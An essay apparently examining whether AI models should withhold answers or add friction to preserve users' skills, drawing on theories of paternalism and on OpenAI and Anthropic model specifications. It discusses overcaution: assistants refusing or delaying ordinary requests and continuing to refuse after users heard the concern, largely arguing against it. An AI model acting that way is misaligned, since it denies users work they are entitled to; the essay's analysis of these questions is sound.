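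Shiffrin's account also applies to designs that seem generous. In *Who Thinks First?*, the software gradually unlocks the AI's abilities as the user engages with the task. It never refuses outright, but its measure of engagement determines when the user has done enough. If a developer built this into an ordinary assistant without asking users, the developer's judgement would replace theirs at every step.

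The political philosopher Jonathan Quong (2011) defines paternalism by a *negative judgement*. A acts paternalistically when A tries to benefit B because A doubts B's ability to advance B's own interests in the situation, even supposing that B has the relevant information. The doubt may concern B's reasoning, willpower or control of emotions. On this view, telling the bookkeeper that skills fade without practice is not paternalistic, since it only supplies information. Withholding the formula afterwards is paternalistic, because it implies that the bookkeeper knows the facts but can't be trusted to act on them. The developer need not feel superior, and may know that they would have taken the finished formula too.

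A request to try first can therefore express both respect and distrust. It implies that the bookkeeper can write the formula but will not decide sensibly whether to bother.

Cornell (2015) argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* that paternalism is wrong entirely because of that implied message. Like an insult, it conveys that the other person cannot judge well for themselves, and it can do so even without force or intent. This may explain why the Cursor story spread so quickly. If, as seems likely, nobody designed the lesson, then neither Dworkin's condition about motive nor Quong's negative judgement applies. But janswist still received the message, and many readers evidently found that funny or insulting.

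### Kinds of paternalism

People who accept that friction can be paternalistic may still think some of it is justified, and philosophers have several ways of distinguishing the acceptable cases.

#### Soft and hard

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn them, a bystander may hold them back, since they presumably don't want to fall into the river. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg built his account of *soft paternalism* on cases like this. A soft paternalist allows interference only when a choice is not really voluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. If the walker knows about the danger and still wants to cross, the bystander must let them. A *hard paternalist* thinks it is sometimes right to stop them anyway.

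A soft paternalist can accept an assistant that asks once whether the user wants the finished formula or help writing it, and mentions that unused skills fade. There is some reason to ask, because people often don't know what they lose by delegating, as the pupils in the Turkish trial did not. The *SIGMA* specification's rule of warning users and then respecting their choice is soft paternalism at most.

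Soft paternalism does not justify other kinds of friction. Repeating a question the user answered the day before establishes nothing new about whether the choice is voluntary. A 30-second wait gives the user no information. It somewhat resembles a cooling-off period, which Hausman counts among the generally unproblematic ways to influence people, but such periods exist to calm strong emotions, and few people asking for spreadsheet formulas are in that state. An assistant that keeps refusing someone who has heard the warning and repeated the request is practising hard paternalism, over something much less serious than crossing a broken bridge.

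#### Means and ends

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes paternalism about means from paternalism about ends. Dworkin calls these weak and strong paternalism. If a driver cares more about safety than convenience but doesn't buckle up, making them wear a seat belt serves their own goal. Forcing a helmet on a motorcyclist who prefers the wind in their hair to safety replaces their goal with another.

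When an assistant asks a user to try first, it questions the user's means if the user is a trainee accountant who wants to pass an exam without AI, but it questions the user's ends if the user is a bookkeeper who would be delighted never to write another formula. The user's request does not contain the facts that distinguish these cases.

Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, goes further than Sunstein about means. She argues that people's choices undercut their own goals so often that governments should sometimes prevent them from acting on those choices. A defender of compulsory friction might borrow this argument, since it permits force but is meant to respect what people want. But Conly would allow force only when the activity really conflicts with the person's long-term ends and the measure works, has benefits that exceed its costs, and is the most efficient way to get the result. The shop owner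 will never need the formula again, so there is no conflict. The trainee may face a real conflict, but there is little evidence that friction built into an assistant improves later unaided performance, and the trainee could switch on a learning mode instead.

Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, explains why interfering with people's means is usually less serious than interfering with their choice of ends. He describes three powers that people use when they act on reasons: recognising which ends are worth considering, choosing among them, and finding ways to achieve the chosen ends. In his example, a recovered alcoholic doesn't want her adult child to drink. If the child has already decided to abstain, she could hide an invitation to a bar. If the child is still deciding, she could exaggerate the dangers of alcohol. Or she could try to keep the child from ever thinking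 of drinking as an option. Each of these intrudes further into who the child is than the one before.

On Cholbi's scale, making the trainee practise for an exam they have chosen to take seems to be the mildest case. Exaggerating the danger of delegation so that the bookkeeper decides to practise would be worse, and hiding from users that the assistant can write formulas at all would be worse still. Cholbi weighs how much an act benefits the person against which of these powers it takes over, so a large gain in skill may justify a small intrusion but not a large one.

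#### Epistemic paternalism

Some paternalism aims to improve what people know. Alvin Goldman, who introduced the term *epistemic paternalism* in 1991, used the example of judges who keep certain evidence from a jury, such as a defendant's past crimes, because jurors would probably give it too much weight. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who defended the practice in a 2013 book, describes it as interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve what they know or believe.

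Friction meant to catch an AI's mistakes resembles the judge's rule, since it controls when people see information so that they judge it better. The user almost certainly wants a correct formula, so the friction interferes with how they pursue that goal, not with the goal itself. But Ahlstrom-Vij requires evidence that everyone affected is highly likely to end up better off in what they know. Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs left overall accuracy unchanged, which falls well short of that standard.

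Friction meant to preserve a skill fits the category less neatly, because knowing how to write a formula is partly an ability, and someone can be well informed without it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), a framework for assistants that people rely on for knowledge, treats the right amount of friction as an open question. It notes that users may find extra context added for their benefit pedantic, and that having to evaluate complicated AI reasoning can burden them so much that it defeats the purpose.

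### The case for doing as asked

Someone can accept all the evidence that delegation weakens skills and still think an assistant should write a formula the user asks for. That view relies on claims about choice, time, knowledge, scale and fairness, each of which can be challenged.

#### People may choose what to be good at

Nobody can be good at everything, so adults choose what not to learn. Most drivers cannot repair an engine, and a bookkeeper who leaves formulas to an AI assistant to spend more time advising clients makes a similar choice. Mill thought that a person's own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, even if another way would be better in itself. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025), a paper on machine-learning systems that support decisions, holds that deskilling "is not necessarily a bad thing" and that the end-user should have the leading role in determining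 who has authority to decide. It adds that deskilling could cause big problems in some domains, and that it is critical to identify them. *Self++* (2026), a design framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, describes how delegation can preserve autonomy when the user sets the goal, approves the plan and can stop or change the work at any time.

People also get better at making choices by making them. Pope, a legal scholar, lists the developmental value of choice among the standard arguments against paternalism, and Hausman warns that a state that shields people from their mistakes may leave them less able to run their own lives. An assistant that tries to reduce offloading by deciding when its user should practise is itself taking over a task that the user might usefully learn to do.

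But few people make an overall choice about what to be good at. The bookkeeper may have decided fifty times to finish today's invoices quickly without ever deciding to stop being good at spreadsheets. Economists use the term *present bias* for the tendency to give extra weight to the present. Suppose that trying to write a formula takes 10 units of effort now and brings 15 units of benefit next month, and that the bookkeeper counts anything in the future at half its value. Today, the effort counts as 10 and the benefit as 7.5, so the bookkeeper asks for the answer. Practising next week would take effort that counts as only 5, against a benefit of 7.5, so the bookkeeper plans to do that. But when next week comes, the effort counts as 10 again. The bookkeeper can go on planning to practise for years without doing it.

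Dworkin mentions a similar argument for seat-belt laws, that people who know they undervalue future benefits might agree to a rule that makes them buckle up. Mill opposed interference but would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because that would end their freedom. Losing a skill also narrows later choices, though much less, and according to Bjork and Bjork's theory the bookkeeper could relearn the formula fairly quickly.

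Present bias is a good reason to doubt that every request reflects a considered choice, but it doesn't show which requests do. The shop owner and the bookkeeper type the same words, yet the shop owner would gain almost nothing from practice next month, so impatience doesn't explain the shop owner's request. Hausman also thinks it is hopeless to base policy on people's "true" preferences. He cites Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, who argue that when someone's preferences conflict, theory gives no basis for deciding which one is real. Asking what the person would endorse on reflection is one attempt to decide.

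#### Time spent on one skill comes out of something else

Every version of Chen and Gero's chatbot that included friction added about two minutes or more to the time needed to write a short paragraph. At two minutes each, ten requests a working day would add up to about 80 hours a year, though probably less for people who have got used to the controls. A trainee accountant might reasonably think that spending those hours on tax law would be better preparation than writing every formula by hand.

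This argument assumes that people decide what to do with the time they save, but at work, employers often decide. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), an essay on AI and human autonomy, describes a cycle in which efficiency gains drive firms to adopt a technology, workers lose skills, and their reliance on the technology then deepens the loss. Its evidence includes the economist Kunst's study of falling demand for skilled production workers, which used wage and employment data from over 160 countries. Those workers did not choose to let their skills go but lost the jobs that used them.

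If a firm sets deadlines that only someone with an assistant could meet, the bookkeeper who pastes in every formula is carrying out the firm's choice. Appealing to the user's right to delegate then protects a decision the user never made. This seriously weakens the case for doing as asked, but friction from the assistant would not help, because the bookkeeper would have to meet the same deadline with a slower tool. The employer is better placed to act, because it can change the deadline as well as the tool.

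#### An assistant sees a conversation, not a life

Mill's most practical objection to interference is that even a very ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders, he argued, have to rely on general presumptions that may be wrong or may not fit the case at hand. Pope lists this as the "best judge argument".

Hausman writes that a paternalist would have to know what people are likely to choose, that they have a better option, and that some measure would lead them to it. A developer can easily learn from conversation logs what people choose, but it is much harder to know whether practising would be better for a given person. In Hausman's example, a cafeteria manager puts fruit at the front to promote health, but chocolate cake may be better today for Mortimer, who has just lost his job. The manager can still reason that health generally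 matters more than sweets, whereas practising spreadsheet formulas does not generally matter more than whatever else a person would do with the evening.

A defender of friction can point out that people are not the best judges of which methods help them learn. Researchers know more about how people learn, though users know more about their own aims. This supports telling users what researchers know, but not deciding for them. *Identity Threat*, an essay on the London School of Economics' blog site, describes Tina, who interferes in Ursula's choice of where to study. Ursula may accept that Tina knows more about education, but probably not that Tina is entitled to guide her choices.

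A system could also try to learn more about each user. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes one that infers people's motives from their behavior and acts on those inferences. Such a system might notice that the trainee has an exam in June. But *Behavior Latticing* warns that companies could use this technology for surveillance and persuasion, that authoritative wording can hide how subjective the system's guesses are, and that people may dislike how much it can tell about them, especially when its conclusions are critical. Watching everyone more closely would help the developer make fewer mistakes about who needs practice, but the shop owner, who doesn't need it, would have to accept being watched too.

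Users delegate decisions as well as tasks, and with decisions, the user's knowledge of their own situation can be a reason for the assistant to hold back. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how using AI models could disempower people, gives "you know your situation best" as an example of a reply that preserves autonomy. If someone asks an assistant whether to leave their partner, returning the question is reasonable, because the answer depends on what matters to them. The same reply doesn't justify withholding a spreadsheet formula, because the assistant knows how `SUMIFS` works and the user knows best whether they need to learn it.

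#### One policy reaches millions of people

A teacher who wrongly holds back an answer can see the student's face and change course, while a developer's default applies at once to everyone who hasn't given other instructions. Suppose that a request to try first takes each person three minutes, and that one person in ten gains a skill they will use. The total gain outweighs the time lost only if the skill is worth more than 30 minutes to that person. If one in fifty gains, it has to be worth more than two and a half hours. Nobody knows the proportion, and it surely differs between spreadsheets, essays and recipes.

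Seat-belt laws also apply to everyone, including careful drivers who will never crash, but a seat belt protects each wearer against a grave risk, whereas practising a formula gives the shop owner no protection. Nine people would have to practise so that the tenth could learn. Dworkin notes that if nobody can tell when paternalism does good from when it does harm, people who judge rules by their consequences should neither adopt a paternalistic rule nor try to decide case by case.

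A developer can sometimes tell which users would benefit from friction. Someone who uploads a worksheet headed "practice exam" is more likely to benefit from a hint than someone who uploads invoices. *It Matters How You Say It* likewise concludes that no single style suits everyone and suggests systems that adapt to the user and the task. Adapting would reduce the number of people who face friction that doesn't help them, but uploads can mislead, since a student may be checking a finished exam and a trainee may be learning from real invoices.

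#### The cost is unequal

Friction that one user barely notices can stop another. Someone with the use of one hand may be unable to hold down the four keys that one of Chen and Gero's versions required. Their 15-second display is harder for people who read slowly, including many who have dyslexia or are reading a second language. Under the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for accessible websites, users should be able to turn off, adjust or extend most time limits, for similar reasons. Chen and Gero also describe an existing tool that makes short prompts slower to submit. A person who writes briefly because English is their third language would wait longer than a fluent colleague who makes the same request in more words.

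Chen and Gero built these versions as experiments, with too few participants to show how the burden varies between groups, so the argument here rests on how the designs work. It also applies to milder friction. Being asked to try first is a minor request for someone who types easily and has a free afternoon, but not for someone with chronic pain who can type for only an hour a day. Some disabled people use an assistant as an aid, like a hearing aid or a wheelchair, and few people would defend an aid that sometimes asked its user to try without it.

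Friction may burden people who are short of time more and help them less. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), participants who had support in structuring a task before handing parts of it to an AI described the burden most clearly in their comments, although the study did not analyse these systematically. The study also notes that structuring a task independently brings cognitive benefits only to people with enough time. A parent with ten minutes before the school run would be interrupted without gaining these benefits.

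Leaving out friction also harms some users more than others. A trainee at a large firm may have a supervisor who insists on unaided work, while a self-taught bookkeeper has nobody to do so. Maier and colleagues also found that people who doubt their ability are more likely to ask for complete answers. So a developer who removes every obstacle out of concern for disadvantaged users may leave some of them less able to manage without the product. This is a good reason to offer such users practice but a poor reason to impose it, because an imposed obstacle applies equally to someone who lacks a teacher and someone who lacks the use of one hand.

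### No default is neutral

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler have long argued that anyone who arranges choices influences the people choosing. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, and people tend to take what is there, so any arrangement affects what they eat. On this view, an assistant that answers at once influences its user as much as one that adds friction, by making delegation the easy option. The case for doing as asked can obscure this influence.

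*It Matters How You Say It* suggests that direct answers, the default style of today's assistants, may unintentionally suppress critical thinking. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that developers fine-tuned assistants to fit their own idea of helpfulness, and that the latest assistants tend to end long answers by offering to do more. For example, someone who asks for one spreadsheet formula may be offered help with the rest of the sheet. A company that earns money from use has a financial reason to favor such offers.

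Hausman accepts that some influence may be unavoidable, but not that deliberate steering is. He sees an important difference between the accidental effects of an unplanned arrangement and the effects of one designed to produce a particular choice. That distinction only partly excuses developers, because they deliberately trained assistants to answer eagerly. But they did so to give people what they asked for, not to make them forget how to write formulas.

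The cafeteria comparison has a more basic flaw. A diner who has just picked up a tray has not asked for anything, so the manager has no instruction to follow, whereas a user who types a request has given one. The closer comparison is a diner who orders chocolate cake and receives an apple, or is asked whether they have considered an apple. The manager cannot defend this by saying they had to serve something, because the diner had already said what they wanted.

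Requests also leave many details open, and the argument succeeds for those. Someone who asks for a formula hasn't said whether they want a line explaining it, a warning about part-payments or an offer to fill in the next column. The assistant has to include or omit each of these, and either choice makes learning or further delegation slightly more likely. A developer may as well choose the options that help people learn, as long as they don't get in anyone's way. This is hardly paternalistic on any of the definitions, because it doesn't replace any judgement the user has made.

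Habits explain many requests, and an assistant's earlier defaults may have shaped those habits. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who had asked for one complete answer usually asked for another on the next problem. But a habitual request is still a choice, and a waiter who respects people's choices brings the same lunch to someone who orders it every day. If the assistant helped to form a habit, the developer has a reason to remind people now and then that they could do something else.

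### Assistants, coaches and friends

People already know how to judge human assistants who help or refuse to. Someone who hires an office assistant expects the letter they asked for. The assistant might say, "You used to enjoy writing these, do you want to do this one?" and few managers would mind hearing it once. An assistant who refused to type the letter until the manager had produced a draft would have misunderstood the job, because the manager decides how to divide the work. But a human assistant is expensive and works limited hours, so even a manager who delegates everything they can still does a lot unaided, whereas someone with an AI assistant doesn't face those limits.

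A coach may push a client in ways an office assistant may not, because the client has agreed to it. Swimmers hire coaches to make them do more than they would alone, and a coach who gave in to every complaint would be failing them. The swimmers' consent covers sessions they will hate at the time, so coaching them isn't paternalistic by Dworkin's definition or Shiffrin's. But they have consented only to swimming coaching, and a coach who refused a swimmer a lift home because the walk would do them good would be overstepping, even if the coach was right. Similarly, a user who turns on a learning mode for statistics has agreed to be pushed in statistics, but not to do exercises when they ask for help with a birthday message.

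Friends have more latitude, even without a contract. A friend can say "you can do this yourself" and mean it kindly, because they have known the other person for years, have seen them do it before and will accept the same treatment in return. They also share the consequences of being wrong, since the other person may stay annoyed with them. But a friend who answered every request this way would soon seem to think the other person could not run their own life.

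Liu and colleagues' ideal of a collaborator who knows when not to help describes a friend or a good colleague. A general-purpose assistant can write in a friend's tone, but it usually lacks the history that gives a friend the right to refuse. Some assistants now keep notes from earlier conversations, which may supply part of that history. Notes cannot supply the rest of the relationship, because the user cannot return the favour and the developer hardly notices if one user stays annoyed. The user can, however, give an assistant a coach's authority by telling it, for example, to make them try every formula first until their exam in June, and can later take that authority back.

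## Whether the user would endorse the friction on reflection

A user who tells an assistant to make them try every formula first has chosen that friction themselves. Most users never give such an instruction, but a defender of friction can argue that many would if they thought about it. This argument appeals to *endorsement on reflection*, the approval a person would give after considering the matter with adequate information. The standard is attractive because it seems to leave the decision with the user. The assistant would withhold the formula for the sake of something the user cares about but hasn't mentioned.

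### The argument step by step

1. The user wants to be competent at the task.
2. Handing the task to an assistant defeats that aim.
3. The user doesn't realise this, or underrates it.
4. Friction corrects the mistake by giving the user practice they would otherwise miss.
5. So the user would approve of the friction after thinking it over.

Each premise is true of some users, but the argument applies only to users for whom all four are true. If an assistant knows nothing about the user, and each premise has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, then all four are true for about 24% of users. The 70% is invented, but the example shows how assumptions that are each likely can still be wrong about most people when combined.

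| Premise | Shop owner | Trainee accountant | Bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be competent at the task | No | Yes, for the exam | Unknown |
| Delegating defeats that aim | There is no aim to defeat | Only if it replaces practice | Slowly, and relearning may be quick |
| Misjudges this | No | Perhaps | Perhaps, but may also underrate their own ability |
| Friction corrects the mistake | No | Only if it suits a beginner | Probably, if they see the correct formula afterwards |

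The shop owner might say yes if asked whether they would like to understand `SUMIFS`, much as most people would like to speak Italian. But that answer doesn't take into account the time and effort of learning. A survey that asked people whether they wanted to keep their skills would collect many answers like this, and a developer could easily mistake them for support for friction.

The argument works best for the trainee, because the exam gives them a definite aim. But asking for one formula on a busy afternoon harms that aim only if it replaces practice, and the trainee may be planning to practise in the evening. People in the experiments on misjudged learning were trying to learn and were wrong about which method taught them most, whereas someone who pastes in a formula to meet a deadline may know they haven't learned anything. If the trainee keeps putting off the planned practice, the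 problem is present bias, and the argument then requires that they would want software to hold them to their plans. Some people would want that, and others would hate it.

The trainee could also endorse practice in general but reject this kind. They would probably learn more from a dozen practice questions on a quiet evening than from a hint while a client waits, especially if they have never used the function and need to see a worked example.

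Whether the bookkeeper would endorse the friction depends almost entirely on whether they still want the skill. If they miss being good with spreadsheets, the rest of the argument holds fairly well. On the Bjorks' theory, they have kept most of what they learned, so a successful attempt might show them that they can still do it. Friction would then correct self-doubt, whereas the argument usually assumes that people are too confident. If the bookkeeper is glad to be rid of formulas, there is no mistake for friction to correct.

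Even when all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people can endorse a goal without endorsing everything someone else might do to bring it about. They also want things other than competence, such as getting home by six or choosing for themselves when to practise. A tenant who wants to get fitter, takes the lift out of habit and would benefit from the stairs can still object when the landlord switches off the lift.

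### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, defines acceptable reliance as the kind that "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The exceptions are when the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or when Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest.

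Claude would therefore answer the request for a formula, as sent, with a formula. If the trainee mentioned wanting to get better at spreadsheets, an exception would apply. The bookkeeper's case is harder. Claude might notice fifty similar requests, but it would have to judge whether they make it reasonable to infer that dependence is bad for the bookkeeper, and Askell and colleagues give no threshold. They do warn Claude against making too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants, and they want it to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them.

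They also leave open what Claude should do about a skill once an exception applies. In their nearest example, someone relies on Claude for emotional support, and Claude can keep giving it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. For a spreadsheet, the equivalent would be to write the formula and say that some practice might help. Similarly, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. So the standard gives Claude a clear reason not to encourage dependence and much less reason to withhold help. It also applies to reliance rather than friction, and someone could regret on reflection how much they rely on an assistant and still resent every time it made them wait.

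OpenAI starts from almost the opposite presumption and reaches a similar result. The 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) instructs the models behind ChatGPT to assume by default that a user's long-term goals include learning and self-improvement. In effect, this grants the argument's first premise for everybody, including the shop owner. But the assumption permits little friction. If the conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, the assistant should mention this briefly and respectfully, and respect the user's decision once they understand the concern. The remark should never become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative".

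OpenAI also makes this rule a guideline, its lowest level of authority. Context can override a guideline even if the user never mentions the rule, and OpenAI puts as many rules as possible at that level, partly to avoid paternalism. A user who writes that a client is waiting has probably given the assistant enough reason to skip any reminder about learning.

#### The resignation letter

One of OpenAI's examples goes further than its rule seems to. A user who is tired of missing promotions says they are quitting tomorrow and asks for help with a resignation letter. In the reply OpenAI approves, the assistant recalls that the user has named a stable income and saving for a home as priorities, says it wants to pause before drafting the letter, and suggests other things to consider. OpenAI counts simply supplying the letter as a violation.

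This is unrequested friction, although it is meant to protect the user's finances rather than a skill. It is better justified than most friction over spreadsheets, because quitting without another job can do serious harm that is hard to undo, and the user had stated the goal themselves. But a draft doesn't commit the user to quitting. The assistant could have written the letter and put the warning above it, which would fit OpenAI's general advice to start on a task while raising questions about it. The stored goal may also be out of date. A user who has since bought the house, or has spent a year deciding to leave, would have to explain why an old remark no longer applies before getting the letter.

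The assistant might similarly tell the trainee, "You told me you have an exam in June, so I want to pause before writing this." This pause would be less justified than the one over the resignation letter, because one formula makes very little difference and the trainee can practise the same evening.

In OpenAI's example of a maths tutor, a developer has told the assistant to guide a pupil with hints and not to give the solution. The pupil tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, but in the approved reply it keeps working through the problem with the pupil one step at a time. The assistant doesn't need to judge whether the pupil would endorse this, because the developer has the authority to set the terms of the product. A general-purpose assistant without such an instruction can't justify friction this way.

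OpenAI also says its models should not pursue goals that materially shape their replies without disclosure and consent, unless someone with the authority to do so has explicitly instructed them to. An assistant that gave deliberately vague answers so that people would work things out for themselves would break this rule, even if it had correctly guessed what they would want on reflection.

#### Later versions and actual behaviour

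Both companies expect to change these documents. Askell and colleagues call theirs "a perpetual work in progress". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 December 2025, mainly to add principles for users under 18, and again on 18 August 2026. The August revision covered teenagers' relationships with assistants, false premises in users' questions, and being clear about what a model can do. OpenAI's summaries mention no change to the guidance on long-term goals, but both revisions included small edits that the summaries don't list, so the exact wording may have changed.

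The documents also describe how the companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the specification, and Askell and colleagues say the same of Claude. OpenAI's essay also describes a default as the assistant's best guess when nobody has stated a preference, and accepts that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. Neither company claims that its model can work out what a particular person would endorse on reflection.

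### What imagined consent can justify

Hardly anyone objects when doctors operate on unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree. Doctors rely on that assumption because the patients can't answer, whereas an assistant's user can be asked and has just said what they want.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who defined paternalism) argued in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose someone would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because they didn't know its value, then learns on Tuesday that it is worth far more. Nobody can make them sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that they would have agreed on Monday. The example doesn't transfer perfectly, since it concerns what an ignorant person would have accepted, while endorsement on reflection concerns what a better-informed person would accept. In both cases, though,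 actually agreeing gives other people permission that they don't get merely because someone would have agreed.

David Enoch, in a 2017 article, thinks hypothetical consent does matter, but only for some purposes. He separates two senses of autonomy, *sovereignty*, which is having the final say over one's own affairs, and *non-alienation*, which is living in a way that fits one's own deep commitments. If a person would consent to a decision, that can show the decision fits their commitments and so can answer the complaint that it is alien to them, but it doesn't give them the final say when someone else has already made the decision.

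On this account, a trainee who takes pride in becoming a good accountant could hardly complain that being asked to try first was foreign to their values, but they could still complain that they had asked for a formula and hadn't got one. A bookkeeper who wants nothing more to do with formulas could make both complaints.

Hypothetical consent is more useful for details that a request leaves open, such as whether to add a line of explanation. The assistant has to guess at these, and the obvious approach is to guess what the person would endorse, as good secretaries routinely do when their instructions have gaps.

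People have the final say over many things they haven't thought about, including what to have for lunch. So a defender of friction can't justify it just by pointing out that a person who asks for a formula often hasn't considered whether to learn how to write it.

### How much reflection to imagine

"Adequate information" could mean one missing fact or everything there is to know. The philosopher Peter Railton gave an example in 1986 that requires only a little information. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves a glass of milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The informed Lonnie has some extra medical knowledge but the same wish to feel better. A trainee who hasn't heard that the exam forbids AI is in much the same position as the actual Lonnie.

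Other philosophers took the idea much further and held that what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew everything relevant, including what each life open to them would be like. Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a person can't know what a life is like from the inside without the tastes and feelings that go with living it, and that going through one life changes how the next one strikes them. Someone who had learned all this might have a different character from the person who started, and it isn't clear why the original person should be guided by what the changed person wants.

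The difficulty arises even over spreadsheets. One imaginary version of the bookkeeper has spent five years mastering them and loves the work. Another has spent those years advising clients and can't see why anyone would do anything else. Both are well informed, and each has come to like the life they have led. Asking what the bookkeeper would want on reflection doesn't tell us which version's preference to follow.

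The more a developer has to imagine what users would endorse on reflection, the more the developer's own values can shape the answer. A company that admires critical thinking will picture a reflective user who wants to be questioned, while one that sells office software will picture a user who wants the invoices done. Both companies may be sincere, but an imagined user can't correct them.

It would be safer to imagine the user as they are, but unhurried and aware of a few specific facts. The assistant could then check its guess by telling the user those facts and seeing what they choose. But this makes friction harder to defend. If a sentence about fading skills would persuade the bookkeeper to accept the friction, the assistant can say it and has no need to withhold the formula. If the bookkeeper hears it and still wants the formula, the defender of friction has to claim that a more heavily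 altered bookkeeper would disagree, a claim that Rosati's objection puts in doubt.

The best argument for friction after a user has dismissed advice is that hearing advice isn't the same as reflecting on it. People with a client on the phone at five o'clock dismiss advice that they would take seriously on a Sunday. Bjork and Bjork also found that telling learners about better methods seldom changed what they did. This is a good reason to raise the subject at a calmer moment, but it doesn't justify holding back the formula when the bookkeeper needs it most.

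### Approval given afterwards

Users may later be grateful for friction they didn't request. In a 1972 article, Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will come to see the wisdom of it. A developer who adds friction could make the same bet about adults. But adults, unlike small children, can already judge for themselves. The friction may also cause the gratitude, so the gratitude may not show that the friction was justified.

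Friction sometimes shapes a user's later approval without undermining it. If an assistant makes a bookkeeper try first, and they are pleased to find that they can still write formulas, their approval rests on an ability they already had. Approval that comes from a change of taste is harder to interpret. After a year of compulsory practice, a person might come to love spreadsheets and be truly grateful, but their gratitude would reveal little about what they would have endorsed at the start.

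Users may also approve of friction because of the effort it demanded. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills made some women go through an embarrassing initiation before joining a discussion group. These women rated a deliberately dull discussion more highly than women who had a mild initiation or none. People seem to look for value in things that took effort, so some users would probably praise friction that taught them nothing. A survey may also miss the users who liked the friction least, because they have already moved to another assistant.

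A user's gratitude, even if sincere, may be weak evidence that the friction was justified. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued in 2009 that "I'll be glad I did it" is often a poor reason for doing something, because people become attached to the lives they end up with. A bookkeeper who practised writing formulas may be glad of the skill, but if the assistant had supplied every formula, they might have been glad of the evenings spent with their children. If they would be glad either way, their gladness can't show which was better.

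Complaints aren't much more reliable, at least early on, since the Harvard physics students underrated the class that taught them more. A fair test would assign friction to users at random and, a month or two later, show everyone how well each group did without help and how much time the friction took. The researchers would then ask both groups, including people who had stopped using the assistant, which arrangement they wanted for the following month. If people who had never had the friction chose it as often as those who had, experiencing the friction probably wouldn't explain the choice.

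The closest evidence so far about whether users would endorse friction on reflection is that many of Chen and Gero's participants wanted an assistant that could switch between questions and direct help. They had spent only an afternoon writing paragraphs, so this is weak evidence of their settled preferences, but they approved of friction that they could control.

### What an assistant can know about a user's aims

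The best evidence that a user would endorse friction is a standing instruction, such as a trainee asking the assistant to make them try every formula first until the exam. The assistant then doesn't have to guess what the user would approve. It is less clear what the assistant should do if the trainee writes "just give me this one" a week later. Under OpenAI's ordering of instructions, a later message overrides an earlier one of equal authority, so the trainee gets the formula.

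Some people would prefer an assistant that keeps the friction in place even if they later ask it to stop. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. A trainee who wants that much firmness may need a product whose operator enforces the friction, as in OpenAI's maths tutor, because an operator's instructions take priority over a user's.

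An assistant can't check whether a user really has an exam, but it hardly needs to. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be warier of claims that would unlock unusual behaviour than of requests to be more cautious, and a request for hints doesn't unlock any. Believing a user who says they already know the function and only want to save time is just as harmless, since at worst they get a formula.

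A stated goal is weaker evidence that the user would endorse friction than an instruction is. Someone who says "I'd love to get better at Excel" may plan to or may just be making conversation, and people mention many more goals than they pursue. The remark is still a good reason to offer practice, and Askell and colleagues treat remarks like it as changing the situation. But it doesn't show how the person would like to learn, or whether they want to do it today.

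Most requests don't indicate whether the user would endorse friction, but some do. Someone working on a practice exam would probably welcome a hint before the answer, while someone who writes "need this in ten minutes" probably wouldn't.

Of these sources, only past conversations can reveal a habit, and a habit is hard to interpret. Two hundred requests for similar formulas are equally consistent with a bookkeeper who is losing a skill they value and one who decided long ago that formulas are the assistant's job. In another OpenAI example, the assistant uses memory for a smaller guess. A user asks who is on the Giants' roster, and the assistant gives the San Francisco team's because it remembers that the user supports them. If the guess is wrong, the user types one more line. A wrong guess about whether someone wants to practise causes more trouble, and the user may also find it presumptuous.

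#### Errors in both directions

An assistant can impose practice on someone who wouldn't have endorsed it, or hand a finished answer to someone who would have wanted to try. For a single request, the first mistake is usually worse, because a trainee who gets a formula can still practise that night, while a shop owner who is made to practise can't get the lost ten minutes back. Over hundreds of requests the balance may shift, since each answer has almost no effect on a bookkeeper's skills but together they may cause the bookkeeper to lose one. This suggests that if the assistant raises anything, it should be the bookkeeper's habit of asking, and that the formula they need today is a poor occasion for a lesson.

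Developers will notice too much friction much sooner than too little, because people who run into friction complain or leave, whereas people who slowly lose a skill have nothing to report. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that one of its models spent thinking before it answered, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. That is a sensible way to set a waiting time, particularly as users could choose a longer one. But such data reflect what people prefer when they ask, and a developer who relied on them alone would remove every request to try first, including those that some users would later have been glad of. If a developer instead dismissed the data because it thought users don't know what is good for them, it would have no check on its own guesses.

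#### The privacy cost of knowing more

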